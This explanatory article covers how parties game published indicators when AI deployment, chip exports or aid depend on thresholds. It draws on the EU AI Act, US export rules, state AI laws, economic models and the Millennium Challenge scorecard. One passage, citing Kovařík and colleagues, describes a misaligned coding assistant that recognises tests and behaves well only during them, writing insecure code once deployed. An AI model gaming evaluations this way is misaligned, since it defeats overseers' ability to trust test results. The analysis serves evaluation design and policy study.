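# Gaming of Published Indicators When AI Deployment or Compute Access Depends on Thresholds

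## What a threshold gate is and where AI rules use one

A threshold gate is a rule that makes money, a licence or a permission depend on whether a published number falls on the right side of a set value. Aid donors have used such gates for years. Laws and company policies on artificial intelligence now use them too, based on the amount of computation used to train a model, the performance of a chip, or the result of a test. These gates are cheap to run and easy to explain, but whoever has to pass one can sometimes change the number without changing anything else.

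The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), a US government agency, makes grants to low-income and lower-middle-income countries. It publishes a scorecard for each candidate country. MCC's *Selection Process* describes the scorecard as ranking the country against others in its income group on about twenty measures of governance, investment in people and economic freedom. MCC's board considers the scorecard, the scope for reducing poverty and the money available when it picks the countries that may draw up a grant proposal. A candidate government therefore has a reason to work on its corruption score as well as to reduce corruption.

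The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model, the kind behind chatbots and many other tools, carries "systemic risk", roughly the potential for harm to society at large. The German trade-press article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* lists the developer's resulting obligations: risk assessment, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), cybersecurity measures and reports of serious incidents. It also cites an estimate by the Austrian regulator RTR that Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, nearly four times the threshold. The European Commission's AI Office began enforcement on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI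 models under the microscope* (2026). Developers now have a reason to keep a model just below the threshold if it would otherwise slightly exceed it.

An indicator is a published measure that stands in for something harder to observe. MCC's corruption score stands in for corruption, and training compute stands in for what a model can do and, through that, for the danger it poses. The threshold is the value of the indicator at which the consequence changes, and the gate is the rule that attaches the consequence to the threshold. Real improvement is a change in what the indicator is meant to measure, such as fewer bribes or a safer model. Gaming is moving the indicator without a matching change in what it is meant to measure, whether or not that breaks a rule.

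This definition covers some innocent conduct. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* points out that an efficient design can reach more dangerous capabilities with less compute than a wasteful model just over the threshold. A firm might adopt the efficient design only to save money and still fall below the threshold without losing capability. A regulator who sees only the FLOP count cannot tell that firm from one that designed its training run to avoid the law.

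Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, a working paper on AI benchmarks (fixed sets of test items that produce a score), put the distinction into an equation:

$$s = q + \xi + \frac{\epsilon}{B}$$

Here *s* is the published score, *q* is the model's true quality, which can't be observed directly, and *ξ* is systematic bias from test items that leaked into the training data, tuning to the test's format, or flaws in the test itself. Random noise is *ε*, and *B* is the benchmark's validity, meaning how well its items still separate one model from another. Real improvement raises *q* and gaming raises *ξ*. Suppose the pass mark is 70 and an honest measurement would give the model 66. Four more points would get the model through the gate whether they came from *q* or *ξ*.

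The equation only keeps track of quantities and is not evidence, and *ξ* also includes unintended distortions. But it shows a problem unrelated to cheating. In the model, *B* falls as a benchmark ages, because its items are too easy for current systems or appeared in their training data. Noise adds a variance of *σ²/B²* to the score, so halving *B* quadruples that variance, and developers close to the threshold start to pass or fail by luck.

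### Gates that reward high scores and gates that reward low ones

MCC's scorecard is a minimum-score gate, which a country passes by scoring high enough. A safety benchmark, which scores a model on a property such as honesty or refusal of harmful requests, would work the same way if a law or a company made release depend on it. The EU's compute line is a maximum-score gate, which a developer passes by staying low enough. Limits on chip performance are also maximum-score gates, as are dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something harmful, such as help to build a weapon or attack a network.

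The party being judged benefits from a score that overstates the truth at a minimum-score gate and from one that understates it at a maximum-score gate. Understating takes less work. If a tester writes poor prompts, gives the model no tools and stops after one attempt, the model will look worse than it is on most tests. A developer who needs to reach a minimum score will complain and ask for a better test, but one who needs to stay below a maximum has no reason to complain, because the low score helps. A low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation can therefore mean either that the model lacks the skill or that nobody tried very hard to find it.

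Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the prompting, tools, training and effort that go into getting a model's best performance in testing. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, compared twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that seven commit to full elicitation. The other five don't specify how thorough the developer's elicitation must be.

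Leaked test items can also help or hurt a developer, depending on the test. A model that has seen the answers during training scores higher, which benefits the developer on a safety benchmark but brings it closer to the limit on a test of, say, virology knowledge.

A single model could face both kinds of gate. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes that the EU combine capability measures with safety benchmarks when it decides which models carry systemic risk. Vanschoren argues that general capability scores are an incomplete guide to risk, because a model with middling scores may still help with a cyberattack, and general tests often miss that. A developer hoping to avoid the systemic-risk label would want its model to score low on capability and high on safety. The developer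 is more likely to game the safety benchmarks, since low capability scores would put off paying customers and high safety scores would not. Vanschoren concedes that skilled adversaries may get around fixed benchmarks, and he also wants red-teaming and monitoring after release. The study is expert advice and does not bind the Commission.

### Four points at which a gate can fail

A party can change the conduct being measured so that the indicator moves but what it stands for does not. US chip controls are the clearest examples. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a licence to export chips above a certain "total processing performance" (TPP), a measure of computing speed. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS further restricts exports of artificial intelligence and advanced chips to China* (2025) gives the main threshold as a TPP of 4,800. A buyer can respond by purchasing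 many chips that each fall below the threshold. In 2023 BIS added a limit on performance density to prevent that workaround, which Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) quotes as "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips".

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips in the mid-2020s but apparently could rent time on the same chips in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were among the world's top importers of AI chips, though some of those chips probably went on to China illegally, so the import figures do not measure renting alone. Chinese firms' access to computing power grew even though the number of chips exported to them stayed low.

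It is unclear whether that was against the rules. BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In November 2026 BIS issued a rule against the practice and, on National Law Review's reading, took the position that its 2023 rule had already prohibited it. If gaming were defined by legality, this case could not be classified until the legal question was settled.

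Most AI gates rely on figures that the developer calculates. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) advises companies to prepare a memorandum recording their "computing assumptions" and their affiliates' revenue, because these determine whether New York's AI safety law applies. Developers have some choice in their assumptions, and they could also misreport the figures. According to EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, New York's attorney general can sue large developers over false statements or missing reports, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These developers have annual revenue above $500 million, so a first penalty would be less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

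Whoever runs the test or compiles the index may have an employer, a client or a sponsor with a stake in the result. When the US government loosened its chip rules in January 2026, it required an independent laboratory to check every shipment of the affected chips to China before it leaves (Federal Register, 2026). The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in any party to the deal, and it chooses the sample that it tests. In Illinois, SB 315 adds independent audits of AI developers' safety compliance, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Under the companies' own frameworks, by contrast, the developer typically runs the evaluation and also judges what the result means.

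A party that cannot change its score on an indicator can try to get the threshold changed. Until January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications to export Nvidia's H200 chip to China under a presumption of denial. The new rule allows case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and it lists the H200 as an example. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the administration agreed to the sales after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. BIS gave American leadership in AI as its reason, and the timing does not prove that the lobbying caused the change. Still, Nvidia got the treatment that a weaker chip might have received without having to weaken the H200.

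Legislators also change thresholds for ordinary reasons, such as consistency with other states' laws. When New York's RAISE Act was first signed in December 2025, it covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million in compute, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. It also covered cheaper models made by distillation, where a developer trains a small model on a large one's output, if the compute cost more than $5 million. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), the final version of March 2026 defines a frontier model by the 10²⁶ figure alone and adds a revenue test for large developers. The amendment brought New York into line with California, but it also seems to have removed the only clause aimed at capable models that are cheap to train.

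### AI gates in December 2026

The newest gate is the BIS rule on rented computing power, which Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives companies headquartered in China or another restricted country, or with an ultimate parent there, access to more than 12 million TPP in total. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the limit also applies across linked data centres. Twelve million TPP is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch figure cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

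| Gate | What is measured | Threshold | Who measures | What follows | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (enforced since August 2026) | Training compute | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | The developer; the AI Office can run its own evaluations | Presumption of systemic risk, with extra duties | *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, Help Net Security |
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Training compute and company revenue | Above 10²⁶ operations; above $500 million a year for large developers | The developer | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | Mondaq, The Paypers |
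| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Training compute and company revenue | Same figures as California | The developer, under a new state office | Registration, published framework, incident reports within 72 hours | National Law Review, The Paypers |
| Illinois SB 315 (from the start of 2027) | Whether the firm is a large AI developer | Law comparable to California's | The developer, with outside auditors for compliance | Duties similar to California's, plus independent audits | The Paypers |
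| US chip export limit | Performance of one chip | TPP of 4,800, or less for dense chips; for China, easier review below 21,000 | The exporter; an independent laboratory for the easier review | No export without a licence | Cleary Trade Watch, Federal Register |
| US rule on rented compute (since November 2026) | Total computing power open to firms from China and other restricted countries | Above 12 million TPP | Exporters and data centres, from customer records | No supply of chips without a licence | National Law Review |
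| Developers' own frameworks | Dangerous capabilities | Set by each developer, mostly in words | The developer | Safeguards first, or a halt | METR |

Of the laws in the table, only the chip rules treat the number itself as a reason to block something, in this case access to computing power, and officials still have discretion. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that applications under the November rule get case-by-case review. Direct exports of H200-class chips to China that meet the conditions are also reviewed case by case. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, although none had shipped by then and Nvidia later halted H200 shipments. MCC's board has similar discretion over its grants. Discretion lets officials refuse an applicant who met a threshold by gaming it, but it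 also lets applicants lobby those officials.

Crossing the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold adds heavier duties but does not prohibit a model. A lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose, in which case its developer must provide documentation and have a copyright policy. The Commission can restrict a model's access to the market and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A FLOP count or test score does not automatically trigger these enforcement powers. The Act will not take full effect until 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), as updated in October 2026.

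Thresholds in the state laws also trigger duties, mainly to publish and report. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to write a framework that covers its capability thresholds and to "comply with" it, according to the text METR reproduces. A developer whose framework promises not to release a model above some threshold is therefore legally bound to keep that promise. This is perhaps the closest any of these state laws comes to making deployment depend on a test result, though the developer chooses both the test and the pass mark.

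Those frameworks tie release most directly to what a model can do. In METR's December 2025 count, nine of the twelve included conditions for stopping deployment and eight included conditions for stopping development. OpenAI's framework, for instance, rules out deploying a model that reaches its "High" level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. All twelve also include provisions for revising the framework.

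Stricter gates were under discussion in Washington at the start of December 2026. In their roundup, Lau and colleagues describe a revised bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, that would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. Its supporters hoped to attach provisions from it to the annual defence bill. They also mention the Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group that wants the government to have authority to halt the release of catastrophically risky models.

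## When passing a threshold takes real improvement and when it takes gaming

Suppose a government or an AI developer scores *d* points short of a threshold. It can gain *r* points through real improvement and *g* through gaming, and it passes once *r* + *g* reaches *d*. Passing is worth *V*, which could be a grant or the profit from releasing a model. Each further point costs more than the last, so let real improvement cost (*a*/2)*r*² and gaming cost (*b*/2)*g*², where *a* and *b* set how expensive each method is.

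At any moment the next point costs *ar* through improvement and *bg* through gaming. If one route is cheaper, the party saves money by doing more of that and less of the other, so the cheapest mix has *ar* = *bg*. Together with *r* + *g* = *d*, this gives

$$r = \frac{b}{a+b}\,d, \qquad g = \frac{a}{a+b}\,d, \qquad \text{total cost} = \frac{ab}{2(a+b)}\,d^2$$

The party closes the gap only if this comes to no more than *V*, which means the gap can be at most √(2*V*(*a*+*b*)/*ab*) points.

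Suppose *a* = 4, *b* = 1, the prize is 100 and the gap is 10 points. The party improves by 2 points and games the other 8, at a total cost of 40, and it would be worth closing any gap up to 15.8 points. Now suppose gaming becomes much harder, perhaps because someone starts checking the figures, and *b* rises to 12. The lowest-cost way to close the 10-point gap is now 7.5 points of improvement and 2.5 of gaming, but this costs 150, which is more than the prize, so the party does nothing. Only parties with gaps of up to 8.2 points still try to pass.

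| Invented example (*a* = 4, *V* = 100) | Cheap gaming (*b* = 1) | Expensive gaming (*b* = 12) | Gaming impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to close a 10-point gap | 2 real, 8 gamed | 7.5 real, 2.5 gamed | 10 real |
| Cost of closing it | 40 | 150 | 200 |
| Largest gap worth closing | 15.8 | 8.2 | 7.1 |
| Real improvement, all parties together | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Gaming, all parties together | 100 | 8.3 | 0 |

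The totals assume that parties are spread evenly below the threshold, one per point on average. Total real improvement is then always *V*/*a*, however hard gaming is, because the extra honest effort from parties near the threshold exactly offsets the effort lost from those who give up. This exact offset depends on quadratic costs and an even spread. Making gaming harder increases total improvement if most parties are close to the threshold and reduces it if most are far below. A regulator who makes gaming harder therefore gets a more accurate list of who deserved to pass, but may not get more improvement.

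Gaming can lead to some real improvement that would not otherwise happen. If gaming were impossible, a party 10 points short of the threshold would do nothing, since 10 points of real improvement cost 200. When gaming is cheap, the party passes by making 2 points of real improvement and gaming the other 8.

### What the scores would look like

In this model, only parties in a band below the threshold make an effort, because those further down have no reason to try and those that have passed have no reason to continue. Scores therefore bunch at the threshold, with too few parties just below it and too many on it. Researchers can use MCC's scorecard to compare effort just below the threshold with effort elsewhere.

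Bunching alone doesn't show whether parties improved or gamed the indicator, since both lead to the same score. The share of the gain that is real, *b*/(*a*+*b*), doesn't depend on the prize or the gap, so a bigger prize draws in parties from further below the threshold without raising that share. Working out how much of a gain was real requires knowing how the cost of improving compares with the cost of gaming, or measuring the underlying quality in some other way.

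At a maximum-score gate, the party starts above the limit and moves down, so scores bunch just under it. Gaming may take an AI developer almost no effort, because weak elicitation is enough to lower the score. As *b* approaches zero, the total effort and the real share of the gain also approach zero, and the band of parties who find it worthwhile to get under the limit grows without bound. Every developer then passes, so a pass carries no information.

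The model is crude in several ways. A government may want less corruption for its own sake, in which case it would keep reducing it past the threshold. The quadratic cost function also makes the cost of a small amount of gaming negligible, so everyone in the model games a little. If even slight gaming risked a scandal, some parties would stay entirely honest. The threshold may also move. MCC's rankings are relative, so a country can fall further below the threshold because other countries' scores went up.

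Real scores are also noisy. A party that can't predict its score exactly will aim above the threshold, and one with several attempts may pass by luck. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025), a computer science paper on decision rules whose subjects adapt to them, comes closer to this situation. The agents in its model try to pass with reasonably high probability and may not fully understand the rule or how their actions affect it.

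### Goodhart's law and work that nobody measures

The problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when someone tries to use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits the law into four variants, only one of which involves anyone trying to mislead.

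Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever the measure and the goal correlate imperfectly. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a text on the theory of artificial agents, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is rarely the best. Similarly, some of the parties that score just above a threshold pass by luck. A regulator who knows how noisy the score is can allow for this.

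Extremal Goodhart occurs when someone pushes a measure outside the range in which the correlation held. Height helps ordinary adults play basketball, but some of the very tallest people have medical conditions that would prevent them from playing. *Embedded Agency* treats this variant as harder to anticipate because the relationship changes sharply and often without warning.

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises causal Goodhart as the case where a measure is correlated with a goal but doesn't cause it, so changing the measure may not change the goal. For example, countries with little corruption may tend to have anti-corruption agencies, but founding an agency need not reduce corruption. In adversarial Goodhart, someone sets out to game the measure. The cost model's *g* covers both cases, because a government that founds a useless agency in good faith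 still changes the indicator without changing the level of corruption.

The harm from optimizing a measure depends on how far the measure can diverge from the goal. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal. If the tail is long, meaning that very large discrepancies are not especially rare, pushing the measure harder can harm the goal. Their analysis concerns a measure pushed ever higher, whereas a party facing a fixed threshold stops once it has passed. A fixed threshold should therefore do less harm of this kind than a ranking where everyone competes for first place.

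A party can also meet a target honestly and do damage elsewhere. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers who have several tasks, some of them hard to measure. One of its examples is the proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would stop teaching creative thinking and communication to concentrate on the basic skills in the test. Students would still learn those basic skills, so this differs from cheating, as when a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her students answers to the statewide tests in 1989 to improve her own rating.

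Holmstrom and Milgrom show that rewarding one task becomes less desirable as performance in competing tasks becomes harder to measure. The best contract can be a fixed wage that ignores measured performance, even when the measure is good and the worker responds strongly to bonuses. Their main results assume that the worker's cost depends only on total effort, so that more attention to one task means less for another. They also assume pay that rises linearly with measured results, normally distributed measurement error and a particular form of risk aversion. A fixed wage works only if the worker would do a fair amount of work without a bonus, which is more plausible for teachers than for some other workers.

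The same thing could happen at an AI company if researchers who would have studied unfamiliar failures work on a safety benchmark instead. As alternatives to a stronger reward, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest restricting the activities that compete with the unmeasured task, or giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A regulator could set a threshold for the risks that tests measure well and send inspectors to examine the others.

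### Scoring rules that favour honest effort

The cost model takes the effort needed for gaming as given, but the choice of scoring rule can change whether improving or gaming takes less effort. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) asked when an evaluator who sees only scores can get people to improve. In their classroom example, a teacher sees a test score and a homework score. One unit of effort adds 2 to both scores if the student studies, 3 to the test score if the student cheats, or 3 to the homework score if the student copies the answers.

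Here a unit of effort is an hour, and gains are points on the grade. If the teacher counts only the test, an hour of cheating adds 3 points and an hour of studying adds 2. If the teacher adds the two scores together, an hour of studying adds 4 points because it raises both scores, while an hour of cheating still adds 3. Studying then earns more per hour, even though it raises each individual score more slowly than cheating does.

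To replace one hour of studying, a student needs 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in all. Because that is longer than an hour, some weighting of the two scores makes studying the best choice. If cheating and copying each brought 5 points an hour, the replacement would take only 48 minutes, and no weighting would make studying the best choice.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's main theorem extends this to any number of actions and scores. If a rule under which a higher score never hurts can induce a given pattern of effort, a simple weighted sum can too, and they give an efficient algorithm for finding the weights. The theorem assumes that the evaluator knows how effort turns into scores, that returns to effort never increase, and that people divide a fixed amount of effort in the way that is best for them. Kleinberg and Raghavan are doubtful about keeping the rule secret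 instead, because people can work it out from the decisions and insiders would have an advantage.

The theorem doesn't cover a pass/fail gate, because it requires that raising some score always improves the outcome, and after a pass no higher score does. Separate pass marks can also undo the benefit of combining scores. Suppose the student has already passed the homework and needs 6 more points on the test. Earning them takes two hours of cheating or three of studying, and the extra homework points from studying are worth nothing. With one pass mark for the total, 6 more points take two hours of cheating or an hour and a half of studying, so studying is again faster. A scorecard with a separate pass mark for each indicator therefore gives a party more reason to game the one it is failing. The drawback of a total is that a good homework score can make up for a failed test.

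Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, start from a bleaker assumption, that all manipulation is waste. People in their model differ in their natural score, which the decision-maker wants to know, and in their gaming ability. The observed score is

$$x = \eta + m\beta\gamma$$

where *η* is the natural score, *γ* is gaming ability, *m* is how easy the score is to manipulate in general, and *β* is the weight that the decision-maker gives to the score. A higher weight makes gaming more rewarding, which makes the score a worse guide to *η*.

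In Frankel and Kartik's numerical example, natural scores and gaming ability vary equally and independently, and *m* is 1. A naive decision-maker takes the score at face value and uses a weight of 1. One who keeps re-estimating the weight as people adapt to it settles on about 0.68. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight is lower than that, and in this example it is about 0.59.

Their formula for the average squared error, with a correction for the average amount of gaming, gives 1 for the naive weight, about 0.32 for a weight of 0.68 and about 0.29 for 0.59. Here, taking the score at face value is no better than ignoring it, which also gives an error of 1. Most of the gain comes from realising that people game the score at all. Lowering the weight further, from 0.68 to 0.59, helps because it wastes very little of the available information but noticeably reduces the reward for gaming.

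The decision-maker has to stick to the lower weight. A weight of 0.59 makes the scores reliable enough that 0.74 would be a better weight to apply to people already assessed, but people who expect that switch will game more. The proof also assumes that the decision rule makes the outcome rise in a straight line with the score, and that people differ in their ability to game. If everyone gained the same amount from gaming, the decision-maker could subtract it. The result can reverse if the decision-maker values the effort itself, as a school might when a test makes students study.

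A gate is far from linear, because a one-point change in the score affects the outcome only if it crosses the threshold. Frankel and Kartik's proof therefore does not apply to gates, but their reasoning supports consequences that grow gradually with the score. They also recommend giving less weight to the data that are easiest to manipulate.

### Raising the pass mark to allow for gaming

A regulator who expects gaming could set the threshold higher. In the invented example with cheap gaming, the party that only just finds passing worthwhile gets 12.6 of its points from gaming. To ensure that everyone who passes has a true quality of at least 70, the threshold has to be about 82.6. A party with a true quality of 75, which deserves to pass, then has to spend about 23 to close a gap of 7.6 points, mostly by gaming. With expensive gaming, a threshold of 72 is enough.

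*Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) derives the best test for a similar situation. In its example, a regulator wants to approve only cars that meet an emissions standard. The manufacturer wants every car approved and can secretly make a car look cleaner than it is, at a cost that grows with the size of the lie. The best test uses a stricter standard than the one the regulator cares about. Cars that appear to meet the stricter standard get the highest chance of approval. Cars that appear to fall short may still be approved at random, with a chance just high enough that faking a better result is no more attractive than telling the truth.

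Suppose, again with invented numbers, that approval is worth 1 to the manufacturer, each unit of falsification costs 0.1, and the regulator sets the test standard 10 units stricter than the legal limit. A car exactly at the limit would need 10 units of falsification, which would cost as much as approval is worth. Dirtier cars would cost more, so the manufacturer doesn't try to get them through. For a car that beats the limit by 3 units, the manufacturer can falsify 7 units and pass for certain, leaving a gain of 0.3, or take the test honestly and pass with probability 0.3. It is indifferent between the two, and Perez-Richet and Skreta assume that it then does what suits the regulator, which is to falsify. All the clean cars pass, some because of falsification, and all the dirty ones fail. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this "productive falsification".

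The result gets worse as falsification gets cheaper. At intermediate costs, even the strictest standard doesn't deter every maker of a dirty car from falsifying, and the regulator has to approve some dirty cars at random so that their makers have no reason to fake a better result. At low costs, some clean cars fail as well. If falsification costs nothing, this kind of test provides no useful information, and the regulator needs a way to detect falsification, such as audits.

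The proof assumes that the designer knows what falsification costs and can commit to the test, including the random approvals. It also assumes that one large falsification costs no more than several small ones adding up to the same change. The model leaves out real improvement, because the manufacturer can't make the car cleaner. Any regulator would struggle to defend approving a failed car on a random draw, but could easily adopt a test standard stricter than the real requirement.

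In the emissions scandal, engineers programmed cars to recognise a test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI system that might do this without being programmed to. In its example, a company runs a coding assistant through 1,000 tests before using it 10,000 times. The company initially assumes a 50 percent chance that the system is misaligned, meaning that it would prefer to write insecure code after release. If a misaligned system wrote insecure code 1 percent of the time in both tests and real use, passing every test would reduce that chance to less than 1 in 20,000. But if the system can tell tests from real use, it can behave well in every test, so passing them all leaves the chance at 50 percent.

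### Minimum standards that reduce safety

A threshold can do harm even when nobody can game it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist firm that adapts it for a particular use. Each pays for its own safety work, with quadratic costs, and they share revenue that rises with the safety of the finished product.

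In the paper's basic example, revenue per unit of safety and both cost parameters equal 1. If the firms split the revenue equally and face no regulation, each adds 0.25 units of safety, for a total of 0.50. If the law requires the specialist, but not the developer, to reach 0.49, the developer can stop its safety work completely, because the specialist has to reach 0.49 by itself and still makes a tiny profit by doing so. The developer's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.25, and safety falls to 0.49.

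That drop is small, but the paper's equations give the same effect for any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5, so a minimum of 0.38 would reduce safety by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that if costs are quadratic and both firms receive some revenue, some minimum below the unregulated level of safety backfires when it applies only to the specialist. A minimum at or above the unregulated level can't backfire in this way.

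Requirements for both firms can work much better. With a minimum of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the finished product, safety rises from 0.50 to 1 and each firm's profit from about 0.19 to 0.25. The firms could not have reached this result through a non-binding agreement, because the specialist acts last and would earn more by doing less than it had agreed. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in the same setting, slightly raising both firms' safety above the unregulated level always leaves both better off. They suggest this may help explain why some companies call for regulation.

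These results depend on customers who pay more for safer products and on a regulator who can enforce actual safety rather than a score. They also make bunching harder to interpret. In the cost model, parties reach the threshold from below, but here the finished product falls to it from above, so a cluster of products at the legal minimum could mean that the law had made them less safe. Laufer and colleagues assume no gaming, but the specialist in the example would have a strong motive to game, because the 0.49 requirement cuts its profit from about 0.19 to 0.005.

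## Did the Millennium Challenge scorecard change policy?

President George W. Bush proposed the Millennium Challenge Corporation in 2002, and Congress created it in January 2004. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, says Bush wanted the United States to work with relatively well-governed countries and pick them by objective criteria. A chosen country develops a "compact", a five-year grant generally worth between $100 million and $700 million, according to a Congressional Research Service report cited in The Rio Times' *Liberian Group Asks US to Pause Aid Funds* (2026).

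MCC also claims that its scorecard prompts reform at no cost to the agency, because governments change their policies to qualify for a compact. It calls this "The MCC Effect". Economists have been looking for the effect since 2006, which makes the scorecard one of the better-studied systems that use thresholds to decide eligibility.

### How a country passes

MCC's *Selection Criteria and Methodology Report for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) lists 22 indicators, all from outside organisations. It sorts countries into three groups by national income per person, with upper limits of $2,155, $4,495 and $7,855. To pass the scorecard, a country must pass at least 11 indicators. It must also clear two "hard hurdles", however many other indicators it passes. It has to pass Personal Freedom, and either Control of Corruption or Government Accountability.

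Three of the indicators (inflation, personal freedom and government accountability) have a fixed pass mark. On the other 19, a country passes by scoring above the median of its income group. The poorest group had 46 members in fiscal 2026, so at most 23 could pass any one of those 19. If all 46 improved by the same amount, no additional country would pass.

A country can also pass because its peers got worse. Suppose five countries score 0.30, 0.15, 0.05, −0.05 and −0.20 on corruption, where higher is better. The median is 0.05 and the fourth country fails. The next year the second country drops to −0.10, the third to −0.30 and the fourth to −0.07. The median is now −0.10, and the fourth country passes with a lower score than it had when it failed. MCC's income groups also include countries that US law bars from receiving aid, such as Sudan and Myanmar, so a civil war in one of them could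 lower the median for the rest of its group. Conversely, a country that becomes rich enough to move up an income group faces stronger competitors and may fail without having changed its policies.

The margins are sometimes small. Liberia failed the fiscal 2026 rule-of-law indicator with a score of −0.06 against a median of 0.00. Fact-checkers at Dubawa pointed this out after a Liberian transit official claimed that the country had passed.

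Passing the scorecard only gets a country considered. The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC) board also looks at whether a country does much worse in one policy category than overall, and at opportunities for US business. In December 2025 the board newly selected one country, Ecuador, to develop a compact, according to MCC. AllAfrica reported that 26 of 76 countries had passed the previous year's scorecard.

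### The corruption hurdle after 2025

Until fiscal 2025, a country had to pass 10 of 20 indicators, including Control of Corruption. The fiscal 2026 rules let a country pass either Control of Corruption or Government Accountability. Because Government Accountability has a fixed pass mark, a government can now clear this hurdle without outscoring other countries or passing on corruption. The democracy hurdle became stricter. The old rules accepted a pass on either political rights or civil liberties, but the new ones require a pass on a single personal freedom indicator. Saldinger (2025) reported in *Millennium Challenge Corporation changes country selection criteria* that the revisions as a whole made it possible for more countries to qualify.

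The change allowed Honduras to pass the fiscal 2027 scorecard, published in November 2026, when it would have failed under the fiscal 2025 rules. It passed 14 of the 22 indicators, but its corruption score was only at the 20th percentile, according to El Heraldo's *Honduras aprueba 14 de los 22 indicadores de la Cuenta del Milenio*. It cleared the hurdle through government accountability, as the El Heraldo column *Honduras y la MCC* explains.

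That card also indicates that the main rules carried over into fiscal 2027. La Prensa's *Honduras aprueba la mitad de los indicadores de la Cuenta del Milenio* confirms there are still 22 indicators. The income ceiling rose to $8,105, according to MCC's *Candidate Country Report for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which lists 91 candidate countries and 13 more that US law excludes.

MCC still considers a failed corruption score. Under its rules, when a country passes only one of the two alternatives, the board closely examines why it failed the other and consults US embassy staff and outside experts. Honduras also passed 14 indicators in fiscal 2026 and received no money. But the board makes these judgements after the countries have been scored, and a finance minister deciding where to direct political effort can see that fighting corruption is no longer strictly necessary to pass.

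### Comparing candidates with other countries

Doug Johnson and Tristan Zajonc at Harvard made the first estimate of the MCC effect in 2006. They found that candidate countries reformed about 25 percent more indicators after Bush's announcement than before it. A country that had been improving on eight indicators, for example, would improve on ten. Their data ran only from 2000 to 2004, when MCC had barely opened, and they did not consider the result conclusive.

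A simple before-and-after comparison can mislead because reform may have sped up everywhere. The usual remedy is difference-in-differences. Suppose candidate countries improved by 2 points a year before MCC existed and 5 points a year afterwards, while countries too rich to be candidates went from 1 point to 3. Candidates sped up by 3 points and the others by 2, so the method attributes the remaining 1 point to MCC. This is only right if the two groups would otherwise have sped up equally, and poor and middle-income countries differ in many ways. A round of debt relief for the poorest countries, for instance, would show up as an MCC effect.

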